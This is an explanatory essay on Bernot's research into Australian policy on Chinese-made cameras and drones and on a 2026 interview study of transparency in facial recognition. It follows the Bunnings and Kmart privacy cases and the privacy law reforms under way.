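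In a 2025 article, Bernot favours the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which is due to take effect in 2027 and will require manufacturers of connected devices to build in security, fix flaws quickly and keep supplying updates. She also describes an Indian rule that since April 2025 has required camera manufacturers to submit their hardware, software and source code to government laboratories before selling in the country. Both measures apply to manufacturers from any country.

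She is more worried about espionage here than she was in 2023. She writes that the national security risks became real with the war in Ukraine, where attackers have sought access to cameras to monitor aid. *Connected cameras* (Chatellier, April 2026), an article from a French regulator, also describes cameras being hacked for military surveillance in conflict zones. These cases mostly involve outsiders breaking into insecure cameras, so they support better standards at least as much as restrictions on Chinese suppliers.

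Alastair MacGibbon of the security firm CyberCX argued to Information Age in 2025 that security standards are much less use against a manufacturer that obeys a legal order from its own government. MacGibbon said that any smart device may have flaws, but that American, Korean and Japanese agencies don't force companies to hand over user data for surveillance. That goes too far, and Bernot had already pointed out that the United States has been linked to espionage through technology companies. Standards are still limited, though, because a manufacturer can change a camera's software in an update after it has passed every test. Control over updates is therefore a reasonable ground for refusing a supplier at a defence site. Bernot's case for common standards is stronger for the hundreds of thousands of cameras in shops, streets and homes, because ordinary criminals are the more likely threat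 there and removal would cost far more.

### Australian policy since then

Australia has moved part of the way towards common standards. Rules under the Cyber Security Act 2024 took effect in March 2026 and apply to consumer smart devices from any country. Manufacturers may no longer ship them with a shared default password, and must provide a way to report flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. The rules cover home cameras and fill some of the gap that Bernot and her colleagues identified. They don't cover equipment made only for businesses or governments, and they are less strict than the EU's act.

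Drone policy has changed less. The New South Wales police announced a six-month trial of DJI drones in February 2026, according to The Strategist's *NSW Police's drone trial* (2026), although the federal police had grounded their DJI drones in 2023. The state's shark-spotting programme has made more than 160,000 flights since 2017, mostly with DJI aircraft. In The Strategist's *Australia is flying blind on Chinese drone data* (July 2026), Tilla Hoja, a China analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, used that programme to argue for a partial ban on Chinese drone companies.

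The drone news site DroneXL (2026) reported that Australia still had no rules at that point on where drone data may go or who may control the software, though Home Affairs was holding a consultation. Hoja worries mainly about who controls the software, which matters even if the data is stored in America. DJI can point to a 2020 audit by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which found that none of three government models sent data to the company or to China. DroneXL accepts the result but notes that an audit can't cover later updates.

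Bernot's proposal has the same problem, since a one-off review of imported technology would miss this too. A rule that let the operator, rather than the manufacturer, decide which software a drone runs would address the problem more directly and could apply to every supplier. DJI doesn't sell a drone that works this way, so for now such a rule would ground the shark patrols much as a ban would.

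## What did Bernot's study of facial recognition in Australia find?

Facial recognition technology (FRT) is software that compares images of faces by converting each into a biometric template, a numerical description of the face, and measuring how similar the templates are. It can run on ordinary security cameras, so a camera that meets every cyber security standard may still identify people without their consent. In July 2026, Bernot and four co-authors published a study of what transparency means in the development and use of FRT, based on interviews with Australian experts. They found five different meanings. They also found that the rules rely heavily on companies choosing to behave well.

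### One face or many

One-to-one matching checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone compares its user's face with the owner's. One-to-many matching searches a database for a face, and the person may never know about the search. Police can run an old CCTV image through a database, or a camera can check people live as they walk past.

One-to-many matching also produces more false alarms. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. A phone makes one comparison at a time, so a stranger will hardly ever unlock it. A shop with 1,000 people on its watchlist makes 1,000 comparisons for each customer, so about one innocent customer in 1,000 will set off an alert. If the shop has 3,000 customers a day, it will get about three false alerts a day.

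The study focuses on one-to-many matching because the interviewees mostly discussed it and thought one-to-one uses were less harmful. Its examples of possible harms include a casino wrongly refusing someone entry and the arrest of a pregnant American woman for a carjacking she had nothing to do with.

### Privacy law and self-regulation

*Typology of transparency as best practice* (Bernot, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) identifies only two mechanisms that direct the use of facial recognition technology in Australia: privacy law and industry self-regulation.

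Under the Privacy Act, an organisation generally needs consent to collect biometric information. The article notes that consent can be implied, and concludes that in practice a minimal notice makes it legal for a supermarket or stadium to collect facial data. The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), takes a stricter view in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), its guide for shops and similar businesses. The OAIC advises that a sign is generally not enough to show consent, and that companies shouldn't normally rely on implied consent for biometrics. A shop that can't get valid consent from everyone must meet one of the Act's exceptions, such as preventing a serious threat to safety or responding to suspected unlawful activity.

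Self-regulation consists of technical standards, codes and companies' own policies. For example, the Biometrics Institute publishes the voluntary "Three Laws of Biometrics" and Good Practice Framework. The industry, too, has been unhappy with the official guidance. Biometric Update's *Biometrics Institute calls for clearer FRT standards in Australia* reported in August 2025 that experts convened by the institute wanted clearer definitions and a better distinction between high-risk and low-risk uses.

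Enforcement has been inconsistent. The Australian Federal Police tested Clearview AI, which identifies people using photos scraped from the internet, without first assessing the privacy risks. In 2021 the OAIC found that the police had breached their privacy obligations, and ordered Clearview to stop collecting Australians' images and destroy those it had. Police staff nevertheless tried two similar search engines in 2023, reportedly without official approval. Bernot and colleagues note that the OAIC has not used its powers to find out whether Clearview complied with the order.

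### Thirty interviews

Bernot worked with Rakibul Hasan, a doctoral researcher in international business at the University of Vaasa in Finland; Milind Tiwari and Peita Richards of Charles Sturt University; and Brendan Walker-Munro, a law academic at Southern Cross University. The team interviewed 30 experts from April 2022 to March 2023. Twelve had technical backgrounds, nine had academic backgrounds and 14 had policy backgrounds, with five people counted in two groups. The experts averaged 10.5 years of experience with facial recognition technology, though ten had only three years, the minimum for taking part.

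The interviewers asked what good practice looked like, whether existing rules prevented social harm and what would improve those rules. The researchers then grouped the answers into themes, using both the transcripts and earlier scholarship. This is a sound way to find out what "transparency" can mean, but it can't show how common any practice is.

Police and technology companies were hard to recruit. Even leading firms often took months to answer, and many then stopped replying, which the authors call "research ghosting". The technical experts who took part may work for more careful companies than those that did not take part, so the study could understate bad practice. The study also relies on experts to speak for the people whose faces the cameras scan. FST describes later research by Bernot on how marginalised communities see the harms, which could help fill that gap.

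### Five kinds of transparency

The table gives the study's five kinds of transparency and applies each to a shop that scans its customers' faces.

| Kind | What people can find out | In a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | How developers designed the system and what data they used | Who made the software, whose faces they trained it on, and how photos reach the watchlist |
| Functional | What the system produces, how often it is wrong and for whom | How many customers it wrongly flags, and whether some groups face more errors |
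| Procedural | The legal basis for using it and who is responsible | Which exception the shop relies on, who audits the system, and what the risk assessment found |
| Public | Where and why an organisation uses it, and what rights people have | Whether signs mention facial recognition, and how to complain |
| Contextual | Why it suits this particular setting and its values | Why this shop needs it, and whether staff and customers had a say |

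Bunnings, Australia's largest hardware chain, is a good test case because a tribunal examined its system in detail. Bunnings used facial recognition in more than 60 stores between 2018 and 2021. The software made a facial template of each customer from CCTV footage and, according to Bunnings, compared it with a database of people who were banned or had committed theft or abuse. In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner found that this broke the Privacy Act. The Administrative Review Tribunal partly overturned that finding on 4 February 2026.

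Bunnings did badly on public transparency. Its signs were unclear and sometimes missing, according to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*. The tribunal also held that Bunnings should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment, as the OAIC reported on the day of the ruling.

Some of the technical and functional evidence was more reassuring. Within milliseconds, the system deleted the templates of people who didn't match, nobody could rebuild a face from a template, and staff checked each match before acting. But this evidence came out in a legal dispute, long after the cameras had scanned customers. Staff checks also make a false match less dangerous, but they don't show which customers the software misidentifies most often.

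The tribunal accepted that Bunnings was unusual. Its stores are large, have several entrances, allow customers to drive in, and stock axes and drills. Staff in a Bunnings store faced threats or abuse at least every two to three days. These conditions help explain why a hardware chain might need FRT when a bookshop doesn't, but contextual transparency would also give customers some say in the decision to use it.

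Despite the failures of notice and procedure, the tribunal ruled that Bunnings was entitled to use FRT for the limited purpose of fighting serious retail crime and protecting people in its stores. A company can therefore have lawful grounds for scanning faces and still hide too much about it. A shop could also disclose everything in the table while scanning people for a trivial reason. Bernot and colleagues partly accept this, writing that their typology cannot explain the larger dynamics of power and control.

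### What the experts reported

The study found that there are no official results on how accurately FRT identifies First Nations Australians, who are heavily over-represented in the criminal justice system. A federal employee in a national security role told the researchers that officials rely on anecdotal reports from people who use the software. The employee said the United States worded its consent terms so that it could keep images for testing, while Australia had "chosen to not have that conversation" with the public.

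This doesn't show that the software works worse for First Nations people, but there is good reason to check. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial facial analysis software made the most errors on darker-skinned women. One of Bernot's technical interviewees criticised that work as dated. Newer software may well be better, but without test results nobody can know how much it has improved for First Nations people. The OAIC tells businesses to guard against bias, but they have no official Australian figures to consult.

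Even insiders find individual errors hard to interpret. One engineer helped design the system behind Australia's automated border gates, which let his family through but stop him. He suspected that his age and sex affected his score but didn't know whether that counted as discrimination. Such gates normally compare a traveller with a passport photo, so this is a one-to-one example in a study mainly about one-to-many systems. A shopper stopped by a guard after a match would know far less than the engineer did.

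The technical interviewees generally knew what good practice required, including international accuracy tests and limits on who can see the data. One said an X-ray check had revealed a surveillance device inside plastic parts from China, and that the company then dropped the supplier. The same person called Australia's testing standards well written but said "there's no mandate anywhere to actually follow them", and attributed this to money and time. Four interviewees knew of cases in which providers had ignored privacy assessments or industry good practice.

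Governments were not always open either. An academic recalled trying to arrange a public discussion in Adelaide about facial recognition in the council's new CCTV system. The council insisted it had never considered the technology, and the researchers then learned from the media that the police were already using it.

Ten of the 30 interviewees said privacy and human rights law urgently needed repair. The other 20 did not necessarily disagree, since the interviews were open conversations rather than a poll. Australia has no national human rights act, and only a few states have enforceable human rights legislation. Only one interviewee thought present regulation was sufficient. He was a developer with 25 years' experience who saw the lack of clear industry standards as a competitive advantage for his firm.

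### Bans or risk-based rules

Critics who favour bans argue that FRT carries the biases of the data and institutions behind it, and that it strengthens companies and governments that already have too much power. They consider transparency necessary but insufficient. Some warn of "transparency washing", in which openness about procedures distracts from the question of who, if anyone, should hold such power. Tom Sulston of the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch told Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026) that there is no responsible way to use FRT in public places.

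Supporters of risk-based rules point out that FRT is already widespread, and would judge each use by whether its benefits outweigh its harms. Their main Australian proposal is a 2022 Model Law that would require reviews of high-risk uses. Edward Santow, who co-wrote it, told Warsi (2022) in an interview in *Face Value* that the law should encourage beneficial uses while setting "clear red lines".

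The two positions overlap. In 2021 the Australian Human Rights Commission, then led by Santow, recommended a moratorium until suitable laws were in place. Several other Australian organisations wanted a halt on the same condition, according to Aniulis (2022). Regulation would replace their moratorium once Parliament passed such a law.

Bernot and her co-authors are closer to the risk-based side. They think FRT has clear value in helping police find leads, and they call for stricter, enforceable rules without proposing a general ban. They share the critics' distrust of disclosure alone. They also insist that public consultation must be able to end in a decision against using FRT, which was not possible in many of the consultations their interviewees described.

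This position doesn't resolve the hardest cases, because the article doesn't set out which uses should fail or who decides when the public and the operator disagree. The article notes that many jurisdictions ban live identification in public spaces, but the European Union ban it cites covers police use and has exceptions, so it wouldn't settle a case like Bunnings.

### The law since the interviews

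The interviews ended before any of the rulings on Bunnings. The article came out five months after the tribunal's decision but doesn't discuss it. The Privacy Commissioner chose not to appeal. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal’s Bunnings decision*, she told retailers to treat the case as a useful example "rather than a green light".

On 1 December 2026 Bunnings announced that it would bring FRT back. It will start in South Australia in February 2027 and Victoria in mid-2027, with the other states and territories following later that year. The company promises to delete images and templates within two seconds if there is no match. Watchlist entries will last 24 months unless the person offends again.

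Lauren Perry, another co-author of the Model Law, called this disproportionate in an AAP story carried by the Kyabram Free Press, because millions of people would have to give up biometric data to catch the few on a watchlist. Bunnings' own figures partly support her. The company recorded 8,066 threatening, aggressive or violent events in 2025–26, but repeat offenders accounted for only 28% of violent or aggressive incidents over the previous five years. A watchlist can't identify someone before their first offence, so it could probably directly prevent an even smaller share.

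Kelly (2026), in *Retailers welcome WA's facial recognition tech trail*, reports a much higher figure from the Australian Retail Council, which attributes about 60% of retail crime to 10% of offenders. The council's figure includes theft and covers other retailers, so both numbers may be right. Bunnings' figure is the better guide to how far scanning would protect its staff from violence.

Both sides can cite polls. The council found 81% support for using FRT to identify people who had threatened shop staff with a weapon. But the share of Australians who regard FRT as one of the biggest privacy risks rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. People can hold both views, especially if they think of the attacker when answering one question and of themselves when answering the other.

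The Commissioner ruled against the department store Kmart in August 2025, and the tribunal will hear Kmart's challenge in early 2027. Kmart used FRT mainly against refund fraud, which makes its case harder than Bunnings'. Under the OAIC's guide, scanning everyone is disproportionate when the misconduct involves neither violence nor a pattern of repeat offending. If the tribunal sides with Kmart, many more shops could justify scanning.

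Australia still has no national law specifically on facial recognition, but its general privacy law is changing. Since June 2025, people have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, according to the law firm CBP (2026). From 10 December 2026, organisations must explain in their privacy policies when software uses personal information to make, or help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. This requirement could cover a system that keeps someone out of a shop.

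A larger reform is still in draft. The Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026) announced a "fair and reasonable" test for handling personal information. According to Hamilton Locke's *Avoiding the regulatory whack-a-mole*, the test would replace several existing privacy principles, including the one that decided the Bunnings case. A company would have to defend scanning everyone as fair, which is closer to what Bernot's interviewees wanted than another notice at the entrance. Consultation closed on 18 September, and the bill does not appear to have reached Parliament by early December.

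Police use of facial recognition remains a separate problem. In June 2026, Western Australia's police began a trial of live facial recognition from a marked van, and the state government promised that every deployment would be overt. McConvey (2026) reported in *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial* that the police had not consulted the commissioner. In the study's terms, the police offered some public transparency but omitted a basic procedural check.
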